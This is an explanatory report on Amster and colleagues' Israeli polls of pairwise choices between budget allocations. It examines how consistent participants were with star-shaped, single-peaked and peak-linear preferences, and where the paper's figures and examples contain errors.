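# Consistency in people's pairwise choices between budget allocations, and what inconsistency means for inferring preferences

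## Comparing ways to divide a fixed budget

In participatory budgeting, citizens help decide how a city or state spends its money. Most real schemes ask people to vote for or against particular projects, each with a fixed cost. Theorists have also studied a more ambitious form, in which every voter proposes a complete division of the budget and a rule combines the proposals into one. To judge whether such a rule serves voters well, we need to know how they compare budgets they did not propose, and the direct way to find out is to ask them to choose between such budgets.

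Suppose a respondent has 100 to divide among defence, education and health, and she thinks the best division is 40 for defence and 30 for each of the others. A division of a fixed total is a *budget allocation*, and hers is written [40, 30, 30]. The allocation she considers best is her *ideal budget*, or peak, denoted p. She is then asked which of two other allocations she prefers, [55, 35, 10] or [20, 15, 65]. This question is a *pairwise comparison*. The example comes from *What Are People's Actual Utility Functions in Budget Aggregation?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025), whose polls supply most of the evidence on this subject.

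Neither option matches her ideal, and two sensible people who share that ideal could choose differently. One might add up the gaps between each option and the ideal, and choose [55, 35, 10] because its total is 15 + 5 + 20 = 40, compared with 20 + 15 + 35 = 70 for [20, 15, 65]. Another might look only at the issue that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount. This person would choose [20, 15, 65], because it gives every issue at least half of its ideal amount, while [55, 35, 10] gives health only a third.

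Each of these habits amounts to a *utility model*, a formula that takes an ideal budget p and another allocation q and returns a number, U(p, q), that measures how good q is for a person with that ideal. People with different ideals can share a model. Someone who adds up gaps but whose ideal is [20, 20, 60] would choose [20, 15, 65], because its gaps add up to only 10.

If a person's choices follow a formula that gives each allocation a number, and she always picks the higher number, then whenever she chooses A over B and B over C, she must also choose A over C. This property is called *transitivity*, and a set of choices that breaks it is a *cycle*. Amster and colleagues describe one participant who chose [25, 50, 25] over [42, 32, 26], then [42, 32, 26] over [25, 32, 43], and then [25, 32, 43] over [25, 50, 25]. No such formula can reproduce those three answers, since it would have to give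 [25, 50, 25] a higher number than itself.

### Why second-best budgets matter

A government has to choose one budget for citizens whose ideal budgets differ. Suppose three citizens want [60, 20, 20], [40, 40, 20] and [20, 30, 50]. Averaging these gives [40, 30, 30], which none of them proposed.

Which citizen is unhappiest with the budget depends on how people compare it with their ideal. If they add up the gaps across issues, the citizen who wanted 60 for defence and the citizen who wanted 50 for health are equally unhappy, since the budget is 40 away from each one's ideal. If they look at the issue that gets the smallest share of what they wanted, the health enthusiast is unhappier, since health gets 60% of what that citizen wanted, while defence gets 67% of what the defence enthusiast wanted. The three ballots record only ideal budgets, so we can't tell from them who is unhappiest.

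A ballot could not realistically ask voters to evaluate every possible budget. Even in steps of 5, there are 231 ways to divide 100 among three issues, 1,771 among four and 10,626 among five. People who design voting rules therefore assume a formula for how voters judge budgets. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues assume that a voter's dissatisfaction equals the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the differences between the voter's ideal and the chosen budget on each issue. They show that, under this assumption, the rule that minimises the average distance to the voters' proposals gives no voter a reason to misstate an ideal. The guarantee does not cover a voter who judges a budget by its worst-funded issue. Other theorists start from other formulas and get different guarantees. According to Amster and colleagues, nobody had tested these assumptions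 on human subjects before they ran their polls.

### The Israeli budget polls

Four researchers from the Open University of Israel and Ariel University built an open-source polling system and ran it with Israeli participants. A participant first reads a short story about what the money is for. In the national version it goes to government ministries such as defence, education and health, and in the municipal version to local purposes such as schools, help for people in need and cultural events. The participant then types in an ideal budget. The form accepts it only if the numbers sum to 100, each is divisible by 5 and at least two are above zero. A "Rescale" button adjusts entries that don't sum to 100. In the researchers' example, it turns 91, 4 and 1 into 90, 5 and 5.

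The system then generates the questions from the ideal that the participant has just stated, so two people with different ideals see different pairs. The instructions explain that the real budget will differ from the ideal. The participant usually works through 10 or 12 pairs, picking one option from each, and there is no button for "no preference". A few polls differ, for instance by asking participants to rank three allocations at once.

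The polls differ mainly in how the pairs are built. One method is to choose pairs on which two formulas disagree, such as [55, 35, 10] and [20, 15, 65] above. Another is to pair a random allocation with a version of it that is closer to the ideal. The number of issues also varies. With two issues, whatever one gains the other loses, so all the possible allocations lie on a line. Three is the smallest number that allows real trade-offs. Polls with three issues account for 2,845 of the responses, those with four for 1,592, and those with five for 725.

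These come to 5,162 participant-poll observations across 67 polls, of which the researchers kept 3,239 after removing people who failed attention checks. A person who took four polls counts as four observations. Such repeats must be common, since the researchers asked the panel company to prioritize people who had already taken part. The paper's abstract gives different totals, with 82 polls instead of 67, 3,408 instead of 5,162, and 1,778 instead of 3,239. Counting people instead of observations might explain part of the difference, but not the extra polls. The totals in the body are safer to use because they agree with the paper's breakdown by number of issues. They average about 77 observations per poll before screening and 48 after, so many of the percentages in this field are based on a few dozen people.

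The participants came from Panel4All, a commercial internet panel that pays its members in points they can exchange for money. At the researchers' request, the company aimed for a demographically representative sample in each poll. But a panel can match the population on characteristics such as age and still consist of people who like answering surveys. In *The First Web-Based Probabilistic Panel in Israel*, Alon describes a Tel Aviv University panel that starts from a probability sample and recruits by phone and mail. She says one advantage over the country's other panels is that researchers can calculate its sampling error. Alon has reason to stress the merits of her own university's panel, but the distinction between probability panels and other panels is standard in survey research. Amster and colleagues report confidence intervals for many of their results, but these are calculated as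 if participants were drawn at random, so they don't account for the make-up of the panel. The researchers also warn against assuming that the results hold in other countries.

### The ideals that people state

Before comparing anything, participants had to name their ideal, and their answers cluster heavily.

| Number of issues | Common ideals, with the number of times people stated each |
|---|---|
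| Three | [40, 30, 30] (445 times), [50, 25, 25] (284 times), [50, 30, 20] (176 times), [50, 20, 30] (146 times), [60, 20, 20] (131 times), [40, 40, 20] (119 times) |
| Four | [25, 25, 25, 25] (128 times), [40, 20, 20, 20] (96 times) |
| Five | [20, 20, 20, 20, 20] (57 times) |

The most popular ideal budget, [40, 30, 30], accounts for between 16% and 23% of the three-issue responses, depending on whether the count includes people later removed for failing attention checks. If a government enacted this budget, more than three-quarters of these respondents would not get their ideal.

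Round numbers dominate, partly because the form accepts only multiples of 5. That restriction does not explain the whole pattern. Seven of the eleven most common three-issue ideals consist entirely of multiples of 10, and those seven account for about two-thirds of the responses in the group. Equal shares are also popular, and an even split is the most common ideal with four issues and with five. With three issues, the form rules out an even split because 33⅓ is not a multiple of 5, but the nearest permitted allocations, [35, 35, 30] and its two reorderings, together appear 253 times. Savings researchers call the tendency to put an equal share into each of N options the 1/N rule. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler described it in 2001 among workers choosing funds for their pensions.

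Several of the common ideals also look like a mixture of judgement and habit. In [40, 30, 30], [50, 25, 25] and [60, 20, 20], the second and third issues get equal shares of what is left after the first, which is defence in the national version. Some people who chose these allocations may value education and health equally, while others may have picked a number for defence and split the rest without much thought.

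This matters because every later step uses the stated ideal as its reference point. Suppose someone types [40, 30, 30] but on reflection would prefer [40, 35, 25]. Offered [40, 40, 20] and [40, 25, 35], they may well choose [40, 40, 20], which is closer to the budget they prefer. But that option is twice as far as the alternative from the budget they typed, so their answer looks like a mistake. Building the pairs carefully cannot remove this problem, although it should matter less when the two options are far apart.

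### What a forced choice leaves out

Amster and colleagues used pairwise choices because choosing between two options takes little effort. They cite a 2015 study of health spending by Chris Skedgel and colleagues, which compared choosing between options with dividing a fixed sum between them. Choosing was easier for participants, but dividing gave more detail about their relative priorities. In the budget polls, participants first divide the budget once, then make a series of choices.

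The drawback of pairwise comparisons is that each answer provides very little information. The 231 possible three-issue allocations form 26,565 pairs, and a participant sees ten or twelve of them. The polls can therefore test a property only where someone has worked out which few pairs would expose a violation. The researchers leave open the general question of which properties pairwise comparisons can test.

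Most obviously, pairwise choices don't show how strongly people prefer one budget to another. A participant who slightly prefers one budget makes the same click as one who finds the other budget intolerable. A hypothesis about amounts, such as that moving halfway to the ideal brings half the benefit, therefore has to be weakened to one about order before this kind of poll can test it.

Forced choices also hide the difference between having a preference and having none. The researchers deliberately left out a "no preference" button because participants could have used it to declare all non-ideal budgets equally bad and hurry through. That is a fair concern with paid participants, but forcing an answer conceals two different states. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes them for the related problem of learning how a person wants an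 automated decision rule to behave. In one, nothing the person cares about favours either option. In the other, two things the person cares about deeply favour opposite options, as in a choice between a thousand strangers and one's mother. Someone in either state who has to answer may do so arbitrarily, and the researcher then sees inconsistency.

Both states could arise with budgets. A participant may see no real difference between [41, 30, 29] and [40, 31, 29]. The same participant may see an enormous difference between deep cuts to defence and deep cuts to health, yet be unable to say which is worse. In either case, if they reverse their answer when a similar pair comes up later, that is weak evidence that they hold contradictory views about public spending.

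### Three meanings of "consistent"

Researchers use the word "consistent" for at least three kinds of agreement, and a participant can show one without the others.

A person's choices are consistent with each other if they contain no cycles and if the person ranks the options the same way when a comparison is repeated in a slightly different form. Checking for cycles requires no theory of what makes a budget good. Someone who always picks the option that gives defence the most money will pass this check, even if their stated ideal gives defence only 40.

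A person's choices can satisfy a general property of preferences, such as that moving an allocation straight towards the person's ideal always makes it better. For a participant with the ideal [40, 30, 30], the allocation [50, 20, 30] lies halfway between the ideal and [60, 10, 30], so the participant should prefer it to [60, 10, 30]. The defence maximiser would choose [60, 10, 30] and fail this test, despite never producing a cycle. Many formulas satisfy the property, so passing the test does not show which of them, if any, a person uses.

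Finally, a person's choices can match a particular formula, such as the summed gaps. This is the most demanding standard, because a formula determines the choice in every pair except ties. Anyone who followed one exactly would never produce a cycle. But a person can rank all 231 allocations consistently, always prefer budgets nearer the ideal, and still depart from the summed gaps by minding a cut to health more than an equal cut to defence.

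A cycle in a person's choices suggests that they had no settled ranking while answering, made a slip, or found two options equally good. A mismatch between their choices and a formula is primarily evidence against the formula. Amster and colleagues report "consistency levels" as percentages for both kinds of test, although the two measure different things. In a poll that compares two formulas, a level of 50% means that the participant's choices matched each formula in half of the pairs. The participant may have answered at random, or may have a consistent ranking of budgets that neither formula describes.

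## Whether people prefer budgets blended towards their ideal

Nearly every formula that theorists use for judging budgets implies that a person likes a budget better if it moves straight towards their ideal. This holds whether the person adds up the gaps between the budget and their ideal or looks only at the worst-funded issue. The Israeli budget polls tested this in two ways, and most answers agree with it. Puzzlingly, people did better on the test of the logically stricter property.

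To move a budget part of the way towards an ideal, we mix the two. A *blended budget* is a weighted average of the ideal budget p and another allocation q:

λp + (1 − λ)q

The number λ (the Greek letter lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the ideal's share of the mix. At λ = 0.5 the blend is halfway between the two budgets, and as λ approaches 1 it approaches the ideal. Suppose the ideal is [30, 40, 30], the other budget is [20, 60, 20] and λ is 0.1. The blend then takes a tenth of each ideal amount and nine-tenths of each amount in the other budget:

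- Defence: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 3 + 18 = 21
- Education: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 4 + 54 = 58
- Health: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 3 + 18 = 21

The result is [21, 58, 21], which still sums to 100. Each allocation has moved a tenth of the way to its ideal. Defence is now 9 short instead of 10, and education is 18 over instead of 20.

A person has *star-shaped preferences* if she prefers every such blend to q, however small λ is, and prefers her ideal to every blend. In symbols, for every q other than p and every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

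U(p, p) > U(p, λp + (1 − λ)q) > U(p, q).

Star-shaped preferences require a person's satisfaction to fall steadily along every straight line from her ideal budget to another budget. Star-shapedness alone does not restrict how budgets on different lines compare.

Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains*, describe these preferences as a multi-dimensional generalization of single-peaked preferences, an older idea about options on a line. With only defence and education to fund, a person whose ideal gives defence 40 has single-peaked preferences if she prefers 50 for defence to 60, and 30 to 20. She may rank 50 and 30 either way, because they are on opposite sides of her ideal. In their 2024 slides, *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Single-Peaked Preferences*, they credit star-shaped utilities to a 1983 paper by Border and Jordan.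 Erel Segal-Halevi, one of the 2024 researchers, also worked on the Israeli polls, which partly test an assumption from his own theoretical work.

The theory long had little evidence behind it. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) says its author knew of no empirical studies of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked, despite the idea's importance in political science. It suggests that preferences may well not be single-peaked when voters care about several unrelated issues at once, as could easily happen with a national budget.

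### The poll with blends

In each of the ten questions of the star-shaped poll, the participant chooses between a random budget and a blend of that budget and their ideal. The blending weight λ runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with 0.5 used twice. A participant whose ideal is [30, 40, 30] might choose between [50, 30, 20] and its λ = 0.5 blend, [40, 35, 25]. An answer is consistent with star-shaped preferences if the participant chooses the blend.

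Exact blends often contain numbers that aren't round. With the same ideal, the λ = 0.7 blend of [40, 50, 10] is [33, 43, 24]. Amster and colleagues suspected that participants might favour or avoid such budgets because of their unrounded numbers, which would bias the answers, so they wrote a version of the poll that rounds each amount to the nearest multiple of 5. If the rounded amounts don't sum to 100, the poll adjusts the largest one to make up the difference. The detailed results come from this rounded version.

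Because of rounding, a blend is usually not quite on the straight line between the random budget and the ideal. In the researchers' example, the ideal is [50, 30, 20] and the random budget is [23, 35, 42], so the halfway blend is [36.5, 32.5, 31]. Rounding gives [35, 30, 30], which sums to 95, and the missing 5 goes to defence. The final option, [40, 30, 30], closes the whole gap on education but only 17 points of the 27-point gap on defence.

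This matters little when the blend is far from both budgets, but when λ is small, rounding can undo the blend. The blend above, [21, 58, 21], rounds to [20, 60, 20], which is the budget it started from. The participant would then see the same budget twice, and the system would still score one as the wrong answer. The published procedure for this poll has no step that discards such pairs, although the poll's software may have had one.

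For the most popular ideal, [40, 30, 30], a λ = 0.1 blend rounds back to its starting budget whenever every issue is within 20 of its ideal amount. This is true of 60 of the other 230 budgets in multiples of 5, or 60 of 170 if the system avoids budgets that give some issue nothing, as the researchers say it generally did. So between a quarter and just over a third of the λ = 0.1 questions might have had no right answer.

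At λ = 0.9, the blend can instead round to the ideal itself. With the ideal [30, 40, 30], for example, the blend of [45, 25, 30] is [31.5, 38.5, 30], which rounds to [30, 40, 30]. The question then works just like an attention check.

### A stricter property

*Multi-dimensional single-peaked preferences* cover more pairs. Take two budgets, near and far. The near budget is closer to a person's ideal if, on every issue, its amount lies between the ideal amount and the far budget's amount, or equals one of them, and the two budgets differ on at least one issue. A person has multi-dimensional single-peaked preferences if she always prefers the closer budget.

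The budget [50, 30, 20] is closer to the ideal [40, 30, 30] than [60, 20, 20] is, because defence is 10 over instead of 20 over, education is at its ideal amount, and health is no worse. The definition does not cover the choice between [60, 20, 20] and [35, 35, 30], even though the second has much smaller gaps from the ideal, because defence goes from above its ideal amount to below it. A person who hates any cut to defence can therefore choose [60, 20, 20] without violating the property.

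Anyone with single-peaked preferences in this sense must also have star-shaped preferences, and the proof is short. On issue j, the blend differs from the ideal by

λp_j + (1 − λ)q_j − p_j = (1 − λ)(q_j − p_j).

Since 1 − λ is between 0 and 1, every nonzero gap shrinks and keeps its sign, and any zero gap stays zero. At least one gap is nonzero because q is not the ideal. The blend is therefore closer to the ideal than q on at least one issue, farther on none, and never on the opposite side of the ideal from q, so a person with single-peaked preferences must prefer it to q. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the ideal to the blend.

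A person can prefer budgets blended towards their ideal without having single-peaked preferences. Suppose someone wants education and health to get equal funding whatever the total, because she thinks the two services depend on each other. Her ideal is [40, 30, 30], and she prefers [60, 20, 20] to [50, 30, 20] because only the first funds the two equally. That violates the single-peaked property. But every blend of [60, 20, 20] with her ideal, such as [50, 25, 25], also funds the two equally, so she can still prefer all of those blends to [60, 20, 20]. Someone with the same ideal who judges a budget only by the issue that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount also violates the property. That fraction is two-thirds in both [60, 20, 20] and [50, 30, 20], so this person is indifferent between them, but the property requires a strict preference.

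### Building single-peaked pairs

At first the researchers built pairs for this property by drawing two random budgets at a time until one was closer to the ideal than the other in the required sense. For the ideal [40, 30, 30], only 3,787 of the 26,565 possible pairs qualify, or about one in seven, so most draws are rejected.

They then considered a method that constructs a valid pair directly. It starts from a random far budget and moves money from the most overfunded issue to the most underfunded one. Suppose the ideal is [40, 30, 30] and the far budget is [5, 55, 40]:

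1. Education is 25 over its ideal amount, health is 10 over and defence is 35 short.
2. Money therefore moves from education to defence. The largest permitted transfer is the smaller of the two gaps, 25, because a larger one would push education below its ideal.
3. The weight λ sets how much of that transfer takes place. At λ = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 25 = 5.
4. Moving 5 from education to defence gives the near budget, [10, 50, 40].

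The paper's worked example ends with the same pair, but its steps contain an error. It uses 10 as the largest transfer, apparently because health is 10 over, and so moves only 2, which gives [7, 53, 40]. Rounding that to multiples of 5 would produce the far budget again, [5, 55, 40], but the paper prints [10, 50, 40]. The error seems to be only in the example, since the algorithm as written gives the printed answer.

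Here λ is a fraction of a single transfer between two issues, unlike in the blend poll, and any third issue's allocation stays the same. This method also rounds to multiples of 5, but if the near budget is identical to the far one after rounding, the algorithm discards the pair and tries again. The published algorithm for rounded blends does not include this check.

### What participants chose

The table separates shares of people from shares of answers. The two can differ a lot. For example, if ten people each give nine consistent answers out of ten, 90% of the answers are consistent, but nobody is consistent on all ten.

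| Poll | People | All ten answers consistent | At least nine consistent | Share of all answers consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends, three issues | 84 | 40 (48%) | 63 (75%) | 88% |
| Single-peaked pairs, three issues | 87 | 66 (76%) | 79 (91%) | 94% |
| Single-peaked pairs, four issues | 30 | 13 (43%) | 22 (73%) | 90% |
| Single-peaked pairs, five issues | 33 | 16 (48%) | 26 (79%) | 90% |

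Amster and colleagues write that a large majority of participants were consistent with star-shaped preferences, which is right if nine consistent answers out of ten are enough. Slightly more than half of the participants chose a random budget over its blend at least once, so they fail the strict standard, which requires every answer to be consistent. Both descriptions are useful, but "88% consistent" does not mean that 88% of people have star-shaped preferences.

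The published breakdowns omit the people with the lowest scores. The breakdown for blends lists everyone who scored 60% or more, so the 4 of 84 people it leaves out presumably scored lower. The three-issue breakdown for single-peaked pairs lists only scores of 90% and 100%, which leaves out 8 of 87 people. Since 94% of all answers were consistent, those eight must have averaged about 55%, little better than chance. The 94% therefore combines a large group who almost always chose the budget nearer their ideal with a few people who hardly followed the pattern.

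For blends, the results by λ cover 71 of the 84 participants, because the researchers could not extract this detail from an earlier version of the poll for the other 13. Participants chose the blend 77% of the time at λ = 0.1, and between 85% and 93% of the time from λ = 0.2 upwards, with no clear trend. Each figure is based on 71 answers, except the one at λ = 0.5, which is based on 142. The fall from 93% at λ = 0.3 to 85% at λ = 0.4 is a difference of six answers and needs no special explanation.

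The researchers expected the low figure at λ = 0.1, since such a blend is very close to the random budget and some people may treat the two as equal. Rounding could explain it just as well. If between 26% and 35% of those questions offered the same budget twice, about half of the answers to them would count as inconsistent by chance. If participants chose the blend 90% of the time on the remaining questions, as they did at larger weights, the overall figure would be between 76% and 80%, a range that includes the observed 77%. This calculation assumes that everyone had the ideal [40, 30, 30] and that the software kept identical pairs, so it shows only that rounding could produce a drop of the right size. Counting the identical pairs in the question-level records would settle the matter.

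The municipal version of the polls, which leaves out defence, gave similar results. Participants chose the blend in 91% of answers, compared with 89% in the national version. On single-peaked pairs, 22 of 32 municipal participants were consistent in every answer, and the other ten gave eight or nine consistent answers. The preference for nearer budgets doesn't seem to depend on defence being one of the issues.

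### Why more people pass the stricter test

Anyone with single-peaked preferences also has star-shaped preferences, so star-shaped preferences must be at least as common. Yet 76% of participants had perfect records on single-peaked pairs and only 48% did on blends. The polls mostly had different participants, but chance differences between groups of this size are unlikely to explain a gap of 28 percentage points.

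Amster and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure distinct properties of behaviour, but that doesn't mean people can have the stricter property and lack the weaker one. By the proof above, an exact blend and its random budget always form a single-peaked pair, so a participant who chooses the random budget violates both properties. The tests do involve different kinds of change. A blend usually changes the amount for every issue, while a single-peaked pair in their three-issue construction holds one issue fixed and moves money between the other two.

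Even after rounding, a blend on three issues almost always gives a valid single-peaked pair if the ideal and the random budget are both in multiples of 5. Rounding an amount that lies between two multiples of 5 cannot push it past either of them. The exceptions are identical pairs and rare ties in which two issues both round down by 2.5 and the adjustment adds 5 to a third that was already at its ideal amount. Apart from these exceptions, the blend poll is a second test of single-peaked preferences, and participants did worse on it.

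A simpler explanation is that the blend questions are harder. In a transfer question, someone whose ideal is [40, 30, 30] might choose between [5, 55, 40] and [10, 50, 40]. They only have to judge whether to move 5 from education to defence, which is far below their ideal. In a blend question, someone whose ideal is [30, 40, 30] might choose between [10, 70, 20] and its λ = 0.4 blend, [18, 58, 24], and would have to compare all three amounts. The transfer method also picks the swap that a participant is most likely to welcome, since it takes from the issue with the largest surplus and gives to the one with the largest shortfall.

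The smallest blends make the test even harder. Sixteen of the 71 participants with detailed records answered inconsistently at λ = 0.1. If none of them gave any other inconsistent answer, ignoring that question would raise the number of perfect records from 40 to 56 of the 84 (67%), without counting any gains among the 13 people who lack detailed records. That would close most of the gap with the 76% on single-peaked pairs, but some of the sixteen surely made other inconsistent choices. On the remaining nine blend questions, participants chose the blend about 90% of the time, still below the 94% for single-peaked pairs.

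The polls with more issues also support this explanation. They test the same single-peaked property, but participants have to compare four or five amounts instead of three. The share of people with perfect records drops from 76% with three issues to 43% with four and 48% with five, about the level of the blend poll. Amster and colleagues see no meaningful change in overall consistency, only a mild trend that might reflect greater difficulty. That fairly describes the share of consistent answers, which falls by about four or five points, but not the drop in perfect records, which is large even for samples of about thirty. They also observe that a few participants with four or five issues have middling scores that do not appear with three. But the three-issue breakdown leaves out the eight people who scored below 90%, so middling scores may also have occurred there.

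A better comparison would give the same people both kinds of question and match the size of the changes. With the ideal [40, 30, 30] and the far budget [5, 55, 40], a transfer of 10 from education to defence gives [15, 45, 40], while the rounded λ = 0.3 blend is [15, 50, 35]. Both add 10 to defence, but the blend takes 5 from each of the other two issues. If participants chose the far budget more often when the alternative was the blend, the cause would probably be having to weigh a change to a third issue. If they chose it equally often in both questions, the gap between the polls would have to come from the size of the changes or from who took part.

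### What ten answers can rule out

For the ideal [40, 30, 30], ten questions cover only a tiny fraction of the 3,787 single-peaked pairs. Someone could choose the nearer budget in all ten and the farther one in hundreds of others. A perfect record therefore means only that there were no violations in those ten questions, and a test built mainly from easy pairs will miss many violations.

Logically, one inconsistent answer refutes the claim that a person always prefers the nearer budget. But the answer could be a slip of attention, or the person may have typed an ideal that does not quite match what they want. It could also be deliberate. Suppose a participant's ideal is [40, 30, 30], and she believes that a new hospital can open only if health gets at least 25. Offered [60, 30, 10] and its halfway blend, [50, 30, 20], she may choose [60, 30, 10] because neither budget gives health enough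 for the hospital and this one gives more to defence. Her choice violates star-shaped preferences but is not confused. The poll does not record reasons, so her answer looks the same as a careless one.

The high rates of agreement still support the theory, since under almost any alternative to these properties people would choose the farther budget much more often than 6% or 12% of the time. But the properties don't settle the kind of choice that causes trouble when people with different ideals must share one budget. For an ideal of [40, 30, 30], neither property covers the choice between [55, 35, 10] and [20, 15, 65]. Defence and education are above their ideal amounts in the first budget and below them in the second, so a person who satisfied both properties on every possible pair could still choose either.

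## Measuring transitivity and the stability of rankings

When neither of two budgets is closer to a person's ideal on every issue, she can choose either one without violating the properties above. We can still check whether her choices are consistent with each other, both within one set of budgets and across sets that differ only in how close they are to her ideal.

### Counting cycles

Suppose a person compares three budgets, A, B and C, two at a time. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight patterns. Six of these match a ranking, one for each way to order three budgets. The other two are cycles, in which the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse.

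With more budgets, a person's answers can contain several cycles, so we need a way to count them. Among n budgets there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. Statisticians call a group of three a *circular triad* if the answers within it form a cycle. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed how to count circular triads using only the number of times the person chose each budget. If a group of three has no cycle, exactly one budget in it beats both of the others. A budget that she chose s times is the winner in s(s − 1)/2 groups, one for each pair of budgets that it beat. Adding up these groups over all the budgets and subtracting them from the total leaves the number of circular triads:

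d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

Their *coefficient of consistence*, ζ (the Greek letter zeta), turns this count into a score between 0 and 1:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max.

Here d_max is the largest number of circular triads possible among n options, which is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even.

Suppose someone compares five budgets. She chooses A over all the others and never chooses E, but she chooses B over C, C over D and D over B. She has therefore chosen the budgets 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 times. Of the ten groups of three, 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9 are not circular, so one is. With five budgets, at most (125 − 5)/24 = 5 groups can be circular, so her coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

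The coefficient depends heavily on which answer is out of place. If she ranks the budgets from A down to E but chooses E over A, that one answer creates a cycle with each of B, C and D, and her coefficient falls to 0.4. If she instead chooses B over A, her answers match a ranking that starts with B, so there is no cycle and she scores a perfect 1. The coefficient therefore can't detect a slip between two neighbouring budgets in a ranking.

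Three budgets can form at most one circular triad, so the coefficient is either 1 or 0. The Israeli poll that checks for cycles uses four groups of three budgets, and its transitivity score is the average of their coefficients.

### Blending two budgets without changing their order

That poll was mainly designed to test a property that concerns pairs of blends. A person has *peak-linear preferences* if blending two budgets with her ideal in the same proportion never changes which of them she prefers. In symbols, for any budgets q₁ and q₂ and any λ from 0 up to but not including 1,

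U(p, λp + (1 − λ)q₁) ≥ U(p, λp + (1 − λ)q₂) if and only if U(p, q₁) ≥ U(p, q₂).

Amster and colleagues' printed definition also allows λ = 1. This must be an oversight, because both blends would then equal the ideal, and the property would require the person to be indifferent between all budgets.

Anyone who judges budgets by their total gap from the ideal has peak-linear preferences. For example, blending [55, 35, 10] and [20, 15, 65] halfway to the ideal [40, 30, 30] cuts their total gaps from 40 and 70 to 20 and 35, so the first budget is still preferred. Someone who looks only at the issue that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount also has peak-linear preferences. If an issue gets a fraction f of its ideal amount in the original budget, it gets λ + (1 − λ)f in the blend, where λ is the weight on the ideal, so the budget with the higher lowest fraction is still preferred after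 blending.

Peak-linear preferences are always star-shaped, provided that tiny changes to a budget never cause a sudden jump in satisfaction. Suppose that moving a budget a tenth of the way to the ideal did not improve it. By peak-linearity, moving the result a tenth of the remaining distance would not improve it either, and the same holds for every later step. These steps get as close to the ideal as we like, so the ideal could be no better than the original budget, which contradicts its being the ideal. Peak-linear preferences are not always single-peaked, however. The person who looks only at the worst-funded issue has peak-linear preferences, but they are not single-peaked, as shown above.

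Someone can also violate peak-linearity for a sensible reason. A person whose ideal split between defence and health is [80, 20] may prefer [50, 50] to [97, 3] because 3 would leave the health service with almost nothing. Blending each budget with her ideal, at nine parts ideal to one part budget, gives [77, 23] and [81.7, 18.3]. Neither would ruin the health service, and she prefers [81.7, 18.3] because it is closer to her ideal on both issues. Amster and colleagues use these numbers to show that the property fails for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that heavily penalises leaving an issue with almost nothing. A change of ranking between blends is therefore evidence against one class of formulas, but it does not show that the person is confused.

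### Twelve questions about three extreme budgets

The poll starts with three extreme budgets, each of which gives most of the money to one issue:

- A = [80, 10, 10], which favours defence
- B = [10, 80, 10], which favours education
- C = [10, 10, 80], which favours health

The smaller amounts are 10 instead of 0 because people may react strongly to an issue that gets nothing. The participant compares the three budgets in pairs. The system then blends all three with the participant's ideal at three different weights, and the participant compares the blends at each weight in pairs. This makes four groups of three questions.

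The paper uses λ inconsistently. In its formula, as in this report, λ is the ideal budget's share of the blend. In its discussion of the results, λ is the extreme budget's share, which matches the blends in the paper's own example and the budgets participants saw on screen. Because the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, both readings give the same questions, but they reverse the order of the results. The figures below are based on what participants saw and give the ideal budget's share in words.

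One anonymous response shows how the scoring works. The participant's ideal was [20, 40, 40].

| Ideal's share | Version of A | Version of B | Version of C | Ranking from the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [80, 10, 10] | [10, 80, 10] | [10, 10, 80] | B > C > A |
| Three-quarters | [35, 32, 33] | [18, 50, 32] | [18, 32, 50] | B > A > C |
| Half | [50, 25, 25] | [15, 60, 25] | [15, 25, 60] | B > C > A |
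| One-quarter | [65, 18, 17] | [12, 70, 18] | [12, 18, 70] | B > C > A |

The researchers calculate three scores:

- *Overall consistency* is the share of the nine blended comparisons that match the answers about the extreme budgets. Here only the choice between A and C in the three-quarters group differs, so the score is 8/9, or 89%.
- *Transitivity* is the share of the four groups without a cycle. All four have a ranking, so the score is 100%.
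- *Order consistency* is the share of the groups that have the same complete ranking. Three of the four do, so the score is 75%.

Two of these scores are lower because the participant chose [35, 32, 33] over [18, 32, 50]. Both options give education 32, so the choice is whether defence or health should get an extra 17. When the options were extreme, this participant had preferred to give an extra 70 to health, but here they gave the extra 17 to defence. They may have liked the nearly even split in itself, or they may have made a mistake.

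Every question in this poll compares two versions from the same group, which differ only in which of two issues gets an extra amount. That amount is 70 for the extreme budgets and about 52, 35 or 17 for the blends. Someone who thinks defence matters most, then education, then health could always give the extra money to the more important issue. That person would get a perfect score on all three measures without ever looking at the ideal they had typed. Peak-linear preferences also predict perfect scores, so the scores alone can't show whether someone has those preferences or is following this much cruder habit.

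### Few cycles, many changes of ranking

Of the 76 participants, 69 (91%, 95% confidence interval 81% to 95%) had no cycle in any of the four groups. A participant who answered by coin flip would avoid cycles in all four groups about a third of the time.

Rankings were much less stable. Only 24 participants (32%) matched their answers about the extreme budgets in all nine blended comparisons, and another 22 did so at two of the three weights. The researchers report that 26 participants (34%) showed full order consistency, meaning they gave the same ranking in all four groups.

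That last figure can't be right if all the definitions apply as written. Anyone with the same ranking in all four groups must also match on all nine comparisons, so at most 24 people could have full order consistency. The software may calculate order consistency only over groups that have a ranking. A participant with the same ranking in three groups and a cycle in the fourth would then score 100% for order consistency but fail to match on at least one of the nine comparisons. Two such people would account for the difference, and seven participants had at least one cycle. The paper's tables also give different sample sizes, 76 and 77. Either way, about a third of participants kept one ranking throughout.

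Agreement with the extreme choices was lowest when the blends were closest to the ideal:

| Ideal's share of the blend | Comparisons that match the extreme choices |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 168 of 228 (74%) |
| Half | 190 of 228 (83%) |
| One-quarter | 194 of 228 (85%) |
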